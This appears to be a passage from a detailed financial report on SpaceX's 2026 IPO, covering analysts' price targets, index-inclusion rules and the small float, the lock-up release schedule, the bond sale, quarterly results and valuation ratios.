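Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*, found that second-quarter AI revenue was 27% above analysts' expectations, but AI capital spending was 47.5% above them. Analysts then raised their 2026 AI forecasts by 25% for revenue and 39% for capital spending. In a DCF, the extra investment counts against the extra revenue, so whether the value rises depends on how long customers keep paying for the computers. Damodaran's greatest worry in June was that SpaceX would overreach in AI, and these figures don't resolve that concern.

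The banks mostly treated the third-quarter results as good news. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)业绩大超预期！小摩目标价翻倍至500美元 大摩、瑞银看好长期前景* (2026) gives three of the new price targets, and the site's report on Citi gives the fourth.

| Bank | Target before the October results | Target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $240 | $500 |
| Morgan Stanley | $300 | $300 |
| Citi | $200 | $240 |
| UBS | $210 | $230 |

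Bernstein kept its target at $268 in November, according to dpa-AFX's *ANALYSE-FLASH* (2026).

Citi also raised its forecast of 2027 profit from $2.14 to $3.25 a share. If the new forecast is right, IPO buyers paid about 42 times 2027 profit. That is still expensive compared with the average of 31 that Tully gives for the seven largest technology companies, but far more ordinary than 95 times sales.

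Owens (2026), in *SpaceX Earnings*, also raised Morningstar's fair value estimate on 21 October but still considered the shares significantly overvalued. In June, Morningstar classed SpaceX as overvalued if it traded more than about 25% above the estimate. If the same threshold applied in October, the new estimate was below about $118. A week later, Owens said the remaining doubt was how long the data-centre revenue would last.

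## Index rules and the small number of tradable shares

Index funds bought billions of dollars of SpaceX stock while analysts disagreed over whether a share was worth $63 or $800. These funds hold whatever their index contains, regardless of valuation. How soon they had to buy SpaceX, and how much, depended on rules that several index providers rewrote in the months before the IPO.

### How an index fund buys a new company

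A stock index measures how a market is doing, using a list of companies that each have a weight. An index fund copies the list, so if a company makes up 1% of the index, the fund keeps 1% of its money in that company's shares. Copying an index takes no research into individual companies, so fees are low. Millions of Americans keep their retirement savings in such funds.

When the provider adds a company, every fund that follows the index has to sell a little of everything else and buy the newcomer.

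purchase = money in the funds × the company's weight

The managers have little choice about timing either. The index counts the new company from the closing price on a set day, and a fund that pays a different price no longer matches the index exactly. This mismatch is the "tracking error" that managers try to minimise, as Randewich, in *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next*, explains. They therefore do much of their buying in the last minutes before that close. The managers of QQQ, a fund of about $430 billion that follows the Nasdaq-100, could decide how fast to buy SpaceX but not whether to, according to The Deep Dive's *Did Nasdaq Rewrite Its Index Rules for SpaceX?*

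### Why a 5% float matters

SpaceX sold 639 million shares in the IPO, which made its float (the shares available to trade) 4.9% of the company. The float is over 90% at Apple and Nvidia. A $10 billion order for SpaceX shares would have been less than 1% of the company's value at the IPO price but almost 12% of its float. Most owners of the other 95% had agreed not to sell yet, so they could not sell even if the price rose.

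Most index providers allow for this by basing a company's weight on the value of its float instead of its full market capitalisation. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), the provider of the S&P 500, published a table in April that shows how much difference this makes. It gives the weight that a new company of any given size would have had in the S&P 500 at the end of March. About $7.5 trillion of index funds follow that index (Quartz, 2026). SpaceX has not joined it, but the figures below assume that it joined at the IPO price.

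| | Weighted by full value | Weighted by float |
|---|---|---|
| Value that counts | $1.78 trillion | $86 billion |
| Weight in the S&P 500 | 3.08% | 0.154% |
| Shares that index funds must buy | $231 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Purchases as a part of the float | 268% | 13% |
| SpaceX in a $50,000 account | $1,540 | $77 |

Weighting by full value would have been impossible, because the funds would have needed more than twice as many shares as the public could trade. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by Quartz, estimated that quick entry would have forced funds to buy about $14 billion of shares, which is close to the float-weighted column.

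Under float weighting, S&P 500 funds buy about 13% of the float of any company that joins, whether the float is 5% of the company or 95%. A small float therefore doesn't by itself increase the effect of index funds' buying on the price. The effect is larger only if the index provider gives the company more weight than its float would justify, as Nasdaq does.

### Nasdaq's faster route and its multiplier

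The Nasdaq-100 contains the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Until 2026, a newly listed company had to trade for at least three months, and could then join only at the annual review or when another company dropped out. Nasdaq (2026) opened a consultation on changing the entry rules on 2 February and announced new ones on 30 March, the day SpaceX submitted its confidential draft IPO filing. The new rules took effect on 1 May.

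A new company now qualifies for fast entry if it ranks among the 40 largest in the index at the end of its seventh trading day. Under Nasdaq's *Index Methodology* (2026), the exchange announces the addition after the tenth day and normally makes it after the 15th. Because of two public holidays, SpaceX's 15th trading day was Monday 6 July.

The Nasdaq-100 has always weighted companies by the value of all their listed shares, not just their float, the shares available to trade. From June 2024 it excluded companies with a float below 10%. Nasdaq then replaced that minimum with a cap on a company's weight, set at a multiple of its float. The multiple was five in the February proposal but three in the final rule, according to the summary of responses by Nasdaq (2026). Accounts of the rule differ because of this change. Under the final rule, a company with a 5% float counts at 15% of its listed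 value, and one with a float above a third counts in full.

In the summary, Nasdaq told critics that the cap was more cautious than the old rule, which counted a company in full once its float passed 10%. That is true for a company with a float of, say, 20%. But SpaceX's float was 4.9% of the company, or 8.6% of its Class A shares, so the old rule would have excluded it, while the new rule gave it an initial weight of three times its float.

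Unlike the other index providers, Nasdaq also had a commercial interest, because it runs an exchange that was competing with the New York Stock Exchange for SpaceX's listing. Most of the asset managers who responded supported fast entry, so the rule had merits apart from SpaceX, but the timing strongly suggests that the listing played a part.

### CRSP and FTSE Russell

The CRSP US Total Market Index, which Morningstar runs, aims to cover nearly every American company that investors can buy. Investments worth more than $2 trillion track it, including Vanguard's largest stock fund. The index added SpaceX after the close on Thursday 18 June, the stock's fifth trading day. It has had a fast track for large IPOs since 2011 (Morningstar, 2026). In April, however, Morningstar relaxed its float requirement to admit companies whose float is a small percentage of their shares but worth a lot of money,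 and SpaceX probably needed that change.

SpaceX's float of $109.2 billion gave it a weight of 0.15% and made it the 106th largest holding, although it was among the most valuable companies in the country. Its market capitalisation that day was $2.4 trillion, which implies a price of about $182 a share. Morningstar's own analysts had valued the shares at $63, but index rules do not exclude stocks for being expensive.

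FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 1000 and other indexes, published its decision on 26 May. Its *IPO Fast Entry and Minimum Eligibility Requirements* (2026) allows a very large IPO to join after its fifth trading day instead of at the next quarterly review. The tradable shares must be worth more than the entire 500th largest company, which was valued at $17.5 billion. No IPO in the previous five years would have met this requirement, according to the accompanying questions and answers, *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026).

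FTSE Russell kept its requirement that the public hold at least 5% of a company's shares and 5% of its votes, but gave newcomers 12 months to meet it if lock-ups were the obstacle. SpaceX needed that period mainly for its votes, since IPO buyers held 4.9% of the shares but only about 1% of the votes.

SpaceX's IPO fell just before the Russell indexes' half-yearly reshuffle, so FTSE Russell delayed adding the company until the close on 26 June. SpaceX was a telecommunications company by revenue, and FTSE Russell's default for that industry is 82% "value", a label for shares that look cheap. The default would have put most of the holding into value funds, even though SpaceX was priced at about 95 times its sales. FTSE Russell promised to assess SpaceX on its own accounts instead.

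### S&P's refusal

S&P Dow Jones Indices considered loosening its rules more than any other index provider. To join the S&P 500, a company must normally have traded for 12 months, have a float of at least 10%, and pass a profit test. On 30 April, S&P proposed cutting the wait to six months for every company and exempting the very largest from the float and profit tests.

S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all three changes on 4 June, eight days before SpaceX's shares began trading. It accepted in its notice that strict rules might make the index less representative but considered consistency more important. Art Hogan, a strategist at B. Riley Wealth quoted by Quartz, thought the decision reflected well on the provider's credibility.

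The rules had rarely kept out a company of SpaceX's size. All 100 of the largest American companies were in the S&P 500 at the end of 2025, and no more than six had been missing at any year-end since 2004. It is harder for a total-market fund to leave out a $2 trillion company, and S&P did relax the float test for its broadest indexes. A company can now join them with a float under 10% if that float is worth at least a tenth as much as the 100th largest company. That threshold would be roughly $11 billion on end-of-2025 figures, and SpaceX's float was worth several times that.

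### What a $50,000 account bought

A saver's exposure to SpaceX depended mostly on which index their fund followed.

| Index | SpaceX joined after the close on | Weight | SpaceX in a $50,000 account | Purchases by index funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRSP US Total Market | 18 June | 0.15% | $75 | about $3 billion |
| Russell 1000 | 26 June | 0.11% (forecast in May) | $55 | over $4 billion for all Russell indexes |
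| Nasdaq-100 | 6 July | 1% to 1.6% (estimate) | $500 to $800 | $4 billion to $13 billion |
| S&P 500 | not a member | none | nothing | none |

FTSE Russell's forecast assumed $70 billion of tradable shares. At the 26 June price, they were worth about $98 billion, which would raise the weight to about 0.15% and the holding to $77.

The Nasdaq-100 figures are the least certain. In a worked example using March data, Nasdaq (2026) gives a company with $180 billion of countable value a weight of about 1%. Three times SpaceX's float was $294 billion on 26 June, which would give it a weight of about 1.6% on the same scale, or less if the rest of the index had grown since March. According to Nasdaq's (2026) announcement of SpaceX's entry, more than $800 billion follows the index, so the funds might have had to buy as much as $13 billion of shares. JPMorgan estimated only $4.3 billion, as reported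 by Randewich. That is exactly 1% of the money in QQQ, so the bank may have left out other funds.

Together these funds had to buy $11 billion to $20 billion of SpaceX, or 11% to 20% of the float, in less than three weeks. That was a lot of demand for one stock, but the purchases were a very small part of most people's savings. Vanguard expected SpaceX to start at 1% or less of each of its funds and to have little effect on turnover or taxes.

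### Did savers pay for insiders' gains?

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, accused SpaceX of making its shares artificially scarce on a scale never seen in an IPO. He expected index funds to add $30 billion to $50 billion of demand. That is well above the total for these three index families, though funds that follow other indexes also bought shares.

In the critics' account, a company sells few shares, and index rules require funds to buy some of them on known dates. Traders buy first and push up the price, and the funds then pay the higher price with savers' money. When the lock-ups end, insiders sell at a price that the funds helped to raise, and savers bear the loss if the price then falls.

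Many individuals made part of this case to the SEC in a form letter, which the SEC published as *Letter Type B*. They argued that 15 trading days are too few for the market to settle on a price and that the multiplier, then still five, would make the index harder for funds to copy. According to research cited in the Deep Dive, fast entry could let new companies raise 6% more money at the expense of existing holders, presumably investors in the index funds. For SpaceX, that would be about $4 billion of the $75 billion.

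SpaceX itself probably did not collect that money. It sold its shares at $135, though the first buyers on the exchange were willing to pay $150. Any amount that index funds added to the price in June went mostly to people who had bought in the IPO, including individuals with brokerage accounts. Lock-ups prevented Musk and most other existing owners from selling to the funds in June or early July, but did not cover the IPO shares reserved for employees and friends.

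Insiders may gain more later, because index funds will have to buy more shares, whatever the price, as the lock-ups end. Vanguard's *Help clients stay grounded on moonshot IPOs* explains that when insiders become free to sell, the float grows and so does the company's weight in float-based indexes. If the funds buy the same proportion of the float as they did in June and July, they will take 11% to 20% of the shares that the lock-ups release. For the Nasdaq-100, this continues until the float reaches a third of the listed shares, when the index counts all of them.

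Savers lose from this only if the price is too high, and index providers cannot determine that by rule. Vanguard supports faster entry because it keeps indexes representative of the market, which is what buyers of total-market funds pay for. Waiting can also be expensive, as it was when Tesla's shares rose about eightfold in 2020 before S&P 500 funds bought them that December.

### Trading on the days the funds bought

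SpaceX's price did not jump when index funds had to buy, which suggests that forced buying did not overwhelm the small float. On 26 June, when funds tracking the Russell indexes had to buy more than $4 billion of shares, the stock rose 0.15% to $153.23. Traders exchanged about $19 billion of the stock that day, almost half of it in the final minutes, so the funds had plenty of sellers to buy from.

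SpaceX shares fell almost 7%, to about $149, on 7 July, their first day in the Nasdaq-100. TIKR's *SpaceX Stock Slides During Historic Nasdaq Debut* describes a wider fall in space companies, with Rocket Lab down 10%, so index trading was probably not the main cause. But funds that had bought SpaceX at the previous close lost almost 7% on those shares in one day.

The new rules may still have affected the price, despite these quiet days. Traders knew the dates in advance, so those who wanted to sell to the funds would have bought earlier, and the price would have risen before the funds bought and fallen afterwards. SpaceX's shares roughly followed this pattern, peaking at $225.64 on 16 June, two days before the first large index purchase, and losing about a third of that price by 26 June. But general excitement about the IPO would have produced the same pattern, and daily prices aren't enough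 to tell the two causes apart.

Funds that followed CRSP's index bought soonest and did worst. They paid about $182 a share on the fifth trading day, and by 7 July those shares had lost 18%, or roughly half a billion dollars on $3 billion of purchases. Nasdaq-100 funds, which waited ten trading days longer, paid about $160. Five days was clearly too short for SpaceX's price to settle, though one IPO isn't enough to show how long an index should wait.

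The critics were right that these rules can transfer money from savers to whoever holds the shares first, but someone with $50,000 in a total-market fund had less than $100 at stake in June. The critics have a better case against the Nasdaq-100, where the multiplier tripled the purchases and an exchange that wanted the listing wrote the rules.

### When SpaceX could join the S&P 500

SpaceX still can't join the S&P 500, even though it made a profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The index's profit test requires positive net income under standard American accounting rules, both in the latest quarter and in the latest four quarters combined. A company can pass without making a profit in all four quarters.

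EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit as Revenue Jumps 161%* (2026) gives the results for the latest two quarters and for the third quarter of 2025. The figures on Google's stock page appear to cover the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Subtracting the results for the first three quarters of 2025 from that year's loss of $4.94 billion gives the fourth-quarter result.

| Quarter | Net income |
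|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | –$2.35 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | –$4.28 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | –$0.54 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $4.40 billion |
| Total | –$2.77 billion |

SpaceX passes the first part of the test but fails the second. It will pass both if it earns more than about $420 million in the fourth quarter of 2026, because the loss from the end of 2025 will then drop out of the total. That looks achievable, although the third-quarter profit may overstate how well the business is doing. It was $1.6 billion more than the operating income Gerut reported, so some of it came from outside SpaceX's ordinary operations.

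SpaceX's float is probably now large enough to meet S&P's 10% minimum. S&P compares the shares sold in the main offering with all shares of the same class, which gave SpaceX a float of 7.5% in June. The number of tradable shares was due to more than double in August as the first lock-up ended, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). That would raise the float to about 15% of Class A shares.

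The 12-month wait is therefore likely to determine when SpaceX joins the index. The company can't join before 12 June 2027, and even then the index committee may leave it out. Under the rules that S&P rejected, SpaceX would have become eligible on 12 December 2026, regardless of its profits.

By the summer of 2027 the purchases could be far larger than they would have been in June 2026. At $150 each, the SpaceX shares that Musk doesn't own are worth more than $1 trillion. If S&P counted $1 trillion of them as float, SpaceX's weight would be about 1.8% based on S&P's table, or $880 in a $50,000 account. The funds would have to buy about $130 billion of shares, more than the entire float was worth when the company listed. But they would be buying from a much larger supply, and the price would reflect a year of trading and several more quarterly reports.

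## Lock-ups, results and the share price since June

When SpaceX listed, its existing owners held 95% of the company but could sell almost none of their shares. Their lock-ups end in stages between August 2026 and the summer of 2027. By early December, up to 3.9 billion of these shares had become free to trade, about six times as many as SpaceX sold in the IPO. The share price was $132.01, slightly less than IPO buyers had paid.

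### Who can sell, and when

Many lock-ups end for everyone after 180 days. At SpaceX, a single date would have freed more than 11 billion shares at once, even without Musk's unvested ones. SpaceX set out different terms for different holders in its June prospectus:

- Musk cannot sell for 366 days, and none of his shares come free early.
- Certain other shareholders agreed to hold about 1.8 billion shares for longer than usual. They can sell in stages from early 2027, and the last stage follows the results for the quarter ending in June 2027.
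- Everyone else, with about 4.7 billion shares, can sell in stages that finish after 180 days.

The 180 days run from 11 June, the date of the final prospectus. The table shows the most shares holders could sell at each stage, compared with the 639 million shares in the IPO.

| Date in 2026 | Reason for the release | Shares, up to | Multiple of the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Second trading day after second-quarter results | 911.5 million | 1.4 |
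| 10 August | Share-price test, which SpaceX did not meet | 455.8 million | none released |
| 20 August | Day 70 | 319.0 million | 0.5 |
| 9 September | Day 90 | 319.0 million | 0.5 |
| 10 September | Day 91, for holders with influence over the company | 59.1 million | 0.1 |
| 24 September | Day 105 | 328.4 million | 0.5 |
| 9 October | Day 120 | 328.4 million | 0.5 |
| 22 October | Second trading day after third-quarter results | 1.3 billion | about 2 |
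| 24 October, a Saturday | Day 135 | 328.4 million | 0.5 |
| 8 December | Day 180 | 797.6 million | 1.2 |

Fortune wrote in August that roughly 900 million shares would be released from lock-up after the third-quarter results, but the October release was over 40% larger than that.

SpaceX tied the two largest lock-up releases before December to its quarterly reports. Employees and early investors may know more than the public about the business, so it is fairer if they sell just after the company has published its figures. But because the results and the newly sellable shares arrive within two days of each other, their effects on the share price are hard to separate.

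### Why SpaceX missed the August price test

Holders could have sold another 455.8 million shares in August if the price had been high enough. The shares had to close at $175.50 or more, 30% above the IPO price, on at least five of the ten trading days from 24 July to 6 August. SpaceX (2026) had scheduled its results for the evening of 4 August, which set those dates. Carter (2026), in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*, reports that the shares closed below $135 on all ten days.

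A test like this releases more shares when demand is strong and holds them back when demand is weak. But it only postponed the sales, because the shares held back moved to the last stage, on 8 December, which grew from 328.4 million shares to 797.6 million.

At the closing price on 4 December, that last block of shares was worth about $105 billion, more than the IPO raised. It equals 6% of the company and more than eight days of average trading. The holders' lock-up ends after the market closes on 8 December, so they can first sell in a regular session on 9 December.

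SpaceX's own lock-up also ends on 8 December. The company promised its underwriters not to issue new shares for 180 days, with exceptions such as acquisitions and employee awards. After that, it no longer needs Goldman Sachs's consent to raise more money on the stock market.

### The 7.8 billion shares that stay locked

| Date in 2027 | Other long-term holders | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| After fourth-quarter results | 351.9 million | none |
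| 18 March | 176.0 million | none |
| After first-quarter results | 351.9 million | none |
| 17 May | 176.0 million | none |
| 12 June, a Saturday | 351.9 million | 6.4 billion |
| After second-quarter results | 351.9 million | none |

Musk could not sell all of his 6.4 billion shares in June 2027, because he has not yet earned 1.3 billion of them and would have to buy another 350 million through options. An SEC rule also limits how much a person who controls a company can sell in any three months to the greater of 1% of the share class or the average weekly trading volume. At the recent average of 94 million shares a day, the limit would be about 470 million shares, or a tenth of what he has earned. He could sell more through a registered offering, which investors holding 12.2 billion shares, almost all the shares held before the IPO, have the right to request.

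The day before the third-quarter results, Musk also announced that he would offer one of his own SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027. Gerut estimates that there are roughly 72 million children and that the gift would be worth $10.5 billion. Even if every child sold at once, which is unlikely, the shares would amount to less than an average day's trading.

### The share price from June to December

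Stock Analysis' *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* (2026) gives the first day's close as $160.95. Two trading days later the shares closed at $211.39, their highest close so far. By late July they were below the IPO price.

| Date in 2026 | Closing price | Compared with $135 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $160.95 | +19% | First day of trading |
| 16 June | $211.39 | +57% | Highest close |
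| 26 June | $153.23 | +14% | SpaceX completes its bond sale |
| 7 July | about $149 | +10% | Most underwriters' analysts publish |
| 3 August | about $115 | –15% | Day before the first results |
| 4 August | $125.33 | –7% | Second-quarter results after the close |
| 12 October | $163.41 | +21% | Week before the next results |
| 20 October | $147.79 | +9% | Third-quarter results after the close |
| 21 October | about $160 | +18% | First trading day after the results |
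| 22 October | about $145 | +8% | Release of 1.3 billion shares |
| 12 November | $139.94 | +4% | |
| 4 December | $132.01 | –2% | Last close before the final 180-day release |

Some of these prices are calculated from reported changes. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose 9.4% to $125.33 on 4 August, so they must have closed near $115 the day before. The 12 October figure comes from Google's page for the next day, which lists a price of $156.76, down $6.65. The same page gives the lowest trade up to then as $104.83, slightly below the split-adjusted $105.32 a share at which SpaceX had valued itself in the xAI merger.

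SiliconANGLE reported that the shares had fallen 16% by early August, which fits these prices only if the fall is measured from the $150 opening trade. The fall from the first day's close was 22%.

By 4 December, shares bought in the IPO had lost 2% of their value, shares bought at the first day's close had lost 18%, and shares bought at the highest close had lost 38%. Most owners from before the IPO had paid so little that they still had large gains, so they were freer to sell at $132 than someone who had paid $160 and hoped to break even.

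### The $25 billion bond sale

SpaceX priced its bonds on 23 June, less than two weeks after its IPO, and received the money on 26 June. According to its second-quarter report, SpaceX sold five sets of bonds, which it must repay between July 2031 and July 2056. The interest rates range from 5.35% to 6.65% and average 5.855%.

$25 billion × 5.855% = $1.46 billion of interest a year

SpaceX had just raised almost $86 billion, but the bonds let it replace the $20 billion bridge loan and keep the IPO money for computers and rockets. The company had also just promised not to sell more shares. Even without that promise, raising $25 billion by selling stock at the 26 June price would have taken about 163 million new shares, or 1.2% of the company. Bondholders get no part of future profits, though SpaceX has to pay them even in a bad year.

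Most of the money replaced an existing loan, so SpaceX's debt rose by only about $5 billion. The new interest bill is $366 million a quarter, about 13% of third-quarter operating income, which is manageable at that level of profit.

### Two quarterly reports

SpaceX has reported results for two quarters since listing. Its company-wide revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, then nearly doubled from the second quarter to the third.

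| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.69 billion | $7.81 billion | $14.58 billion |
| Operating income | –$1.94 billion | –$0.14 billion | $2.79 billion |
| Interest, other items and tax | –$2.33 billion | –$0.40 billion | +$1.61 billion |
| Net income | –$4.28 billion | –$0.54 billion | $4.40 billion |
| Capital spending | $10.1 billion | $18.4 billion | $19.6 billion |

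Second-quarter revenue was 14.6% above analysts' forecasts, according to Patra and Kapadia. The $541 million loss was less than half what analysts had expected (Condon, *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream*, Associated Press, 2026).

SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the third quarter. Gerut takes the figures from the company's SEC filing, and they match those in Condon (2026), *SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses*. Revenue was 13% above forecasts and operating income 20% above. Renting out computers supplied much of the growth. SpaceX lost $1.05 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to EconoTimes. Gerut gives that loss as $5.5 billion, which is the size of the improvement between the two quarters.

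### Why net income exceeded operating income

SpaceX's third-quarter net income was $1.6 billion higher than its operating income. Net income is usually lower because companies have to pay interest and tax.

Interest on the company's cash can explain only part of the difference. SpaceX had $100 billion of cash and securities at the end of June. At 4% a year, that would earn $1 billion in a quarter, leaving less than $0.4 billion after the second quarter's interest costs of $629 million. The other $1.2 billion or more probably came from investments that rose in value, a tax credit, or both. Cryptocurrency is unlikely to be the main source, since SpaceX's digital assets were worth only $1.1 billion in June and would have had to more than double in value.

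Gains like these can easily reverse. In the first quarter, other income and expenses cost SpaceX a net $1.9 billion, almost half of its net loss. Operating income is a steadier measure of the business, and it also improved, by $2.9 billion in three months. The results would have been good without the extra $1.6 billion, but multiplying $4.4 billion by four will overestimate what SpaceX earns in a year.

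### The forecast for early 2027

On 20 October Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027. The midpoint, $35 billion, is 2.4 times third-quarter revenue and more than seven times revenue a year earlier. At that rate, annual revenue would be $140 billion.

SpaceX also raised its planned fourth-quarter capital spending to between $35 billion and $40 billion, according to Investing.com's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)* (2026). With the $48 billion spent in the first nine months, that would bring the total for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion. Just before the results, analysts had expected about $70 billion. Johnsen defended the spending, saying that new computers pay for themselves in less than a year at current prices. His claim is consistent with the terms of the Google contract, but current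 prices depend on AI computing staying scarce.

SpaceX had $51.3 billion of cash and equivalents at the end of September, down from $93.5 billion three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). Capital spending accounts for less than half of the drop. SpaceX may have moved some of the money into securities, which this figure excludes, so the $42 billion may not all have been spent. Two quarters of spending at the planned rate would cost $70 billion to $80 billion. SpaceX would need its businesses to supply a large part of that, or it would have to find new investors or lenders.

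Musk's own target is far higher. In August he told investors that SpaceX was aiming for $1 trillion of revenue in 2030, a year earlier than previously planned, with a "non-zero chance" of reaching it in 2029. That is more than thirty times annualized second-quarter revenue of $31 billion, and about seven times the level forecast for early 2027, though The Next Web describes it as roughly tenfold growth.

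### What moved the shares

The shares fell most steeply before any lock-up ended. They lost more than 36% between 16 June and 24 July, while the public could trade only the IPO shares. Investors may have sold because they expected the August release of locked-up shares, but the timetable had been in the prospectus since 3 June, so those who paid $211 could have known about it before they bought. SpaceX had also not published any results since its listing.

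The price more likely fell because it had risen too far. In the two trading days after the debut, buyers added about $660 billion, or 35 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue, to the company's value. They can hardly have learned enough about SpaceX in that time to justify the increase. Because the float was so small, a fairly small group of eager buyers could set the price, and it fell when they stopped buying.

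The bond sale explains little of the fall in the share price between 16 and 26 June. About half of the fall had already happened by the 18th, five days before SpaceX priced the bonds, and the sale added little to the company's total debt.

The wider stock market was probably not the main cause of the fall, because it very rarely loses a third of its value in less than six weeks. Other space companies also fell sharply on 7 July, so investors' views of the industry probably affected the price on some days.

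In August, the shares rose 9.4% on the day of SpaceX's first results, before the company published them, and then fell more than 8% in after-hours trading. The Next Web puts the fall at 11% and attributes it to the gap between revenue and spending. Capital spending was more than twice revenue that quarter, and Musk spent part of the call describing robot-run factories on the Moon, which he admitted "sounds totally nuts". But 911.5 million shares were also due to come out of lock-up two days later. If the 11% fall lasted until the close, the shares ended only about 3% below their price before the rally, so the results seem mainly to have disappointed people who bought during it.

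The following two months are the best evidence that the lock-ups don't fully explain the share price. From 6 August to 9 October, holders became free to sell up to 2.3 billion shares, three and a half times as many as were sold in the IPO. Over roughly the same period, the price rose by 43%, from about $115 to $163.41. SpaceX published no quarterly results in those weeks. Three explanations fit the timing: investors may have expected a strong third quarter, they may have been relieved that the first results release had passed without a collapse, and index funds had to buy more shares as the float grew.

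New supply probably contributed to the falls in the share price in October. The shares lost almost 10% between 12 October and the results on 20 October, as the largest lock-up release of the year approached. They rose about 8% the day after the results, then fell about 9% on 22 October, when holders could start selling another 1.3 billion shares. Investors had known the results and the spending plan for a full trading day by then, so neither explains the reversal well.

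About 197 million shares traded that day, roughly twice the recent average. Even if all of them came from the new release, holders sold only 15% of the shares it freed them to sell. The fall is therefore not evidence that insiders were rushing to sell. Buyers may have lowered their offers because they knew how many more shares could still be sold.

Judging by the two sets of results, investors seem willing to accept very large spending on computers when SpaceX can point to customers who will soon pay for them. In October the company planned to spend about twice as much in one quarter as the sum that had upset investors in August, yet the shares rose at first because of its revenue forecast.

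Since 22 October the shares have drifted down another 9%, despite some good news. EconoTimes reports that SpaceX caught a returning Starship upper stage with its launch tower on 14 November, although the booster had exploded the day before. The FCC approved the orbital data centres later that month. The decline is consistent with both the approach of the December lock-up release and concern about how SpaceX will pay for its plans, since the company can again sell new shares from the same day. Daily prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Trading after 8 December will test the first fairly soon, but not the second.

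### The valuation in December

SpaceX's market value was slightly higher on 4 December than at its IPO, although its share price was lower. At $132.01 each, the 13.58 billion shares outstanding in October were worth $1.79 trillion, compared with $1.77 trillion in June. The number of shares had grown by more than the price had fallen, mostly because SpaceX paid for Cursor in stock.

The price-to-sales ratio depends heavily on which year's sales it uses. The latest 12 months include the last quarter of 2025, when sales were $4.96 billion. This is the 2025 total minus sales for the first three quarters, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit After a Year-Earlier Loss* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure, $5.58 billion.

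$4.96 billion + $4.69 billion + $7.81 billion + $14.58 billion = $32.0 billion

$1.79 trillion ÷ $32.0 billion = 56

| Revenue used | Ratio at the IPO | Ratio on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | 95 | 96 |
| Latest 12 months | 91 | 56 |
| Latest quarter, times four | 94 | 31 |
| Forecast for early 2027, times four | none available | 13 |

The ratio of 96 is out of date because it leaves out three quarters of very fast growth. The ratio of 56 is the fairest comparison with the 91 at the IPO. That is a fall of almost two fifths while the share price hardly changed, so SpaceX's growth has justified part of its valuation. IPO buyers were right to expect fast growth, but their return has been poor so far because the $135 price already included a great deal of it. Investors may also value the new revenue less highly, since much of it is rent from customers who can leave at short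 notice.

A ratio of 13 would be much easier to justify, but it includes sales that SpaceX has yet to make and does not measure profit. Carter applies the third quarter's operating margin of 19% to $140 billion of revenue and subtracts 21% for tax, which leaves about $21 billion a year. The company's value in December was 85 times that. Citi's forecast of $3.25 a share for 2027 gives a ratio of only 41, because it implies about twice as much profit. To earn that much, SpaceX would have to keep growing after the first quarter of 2027, raise its margin, or both.
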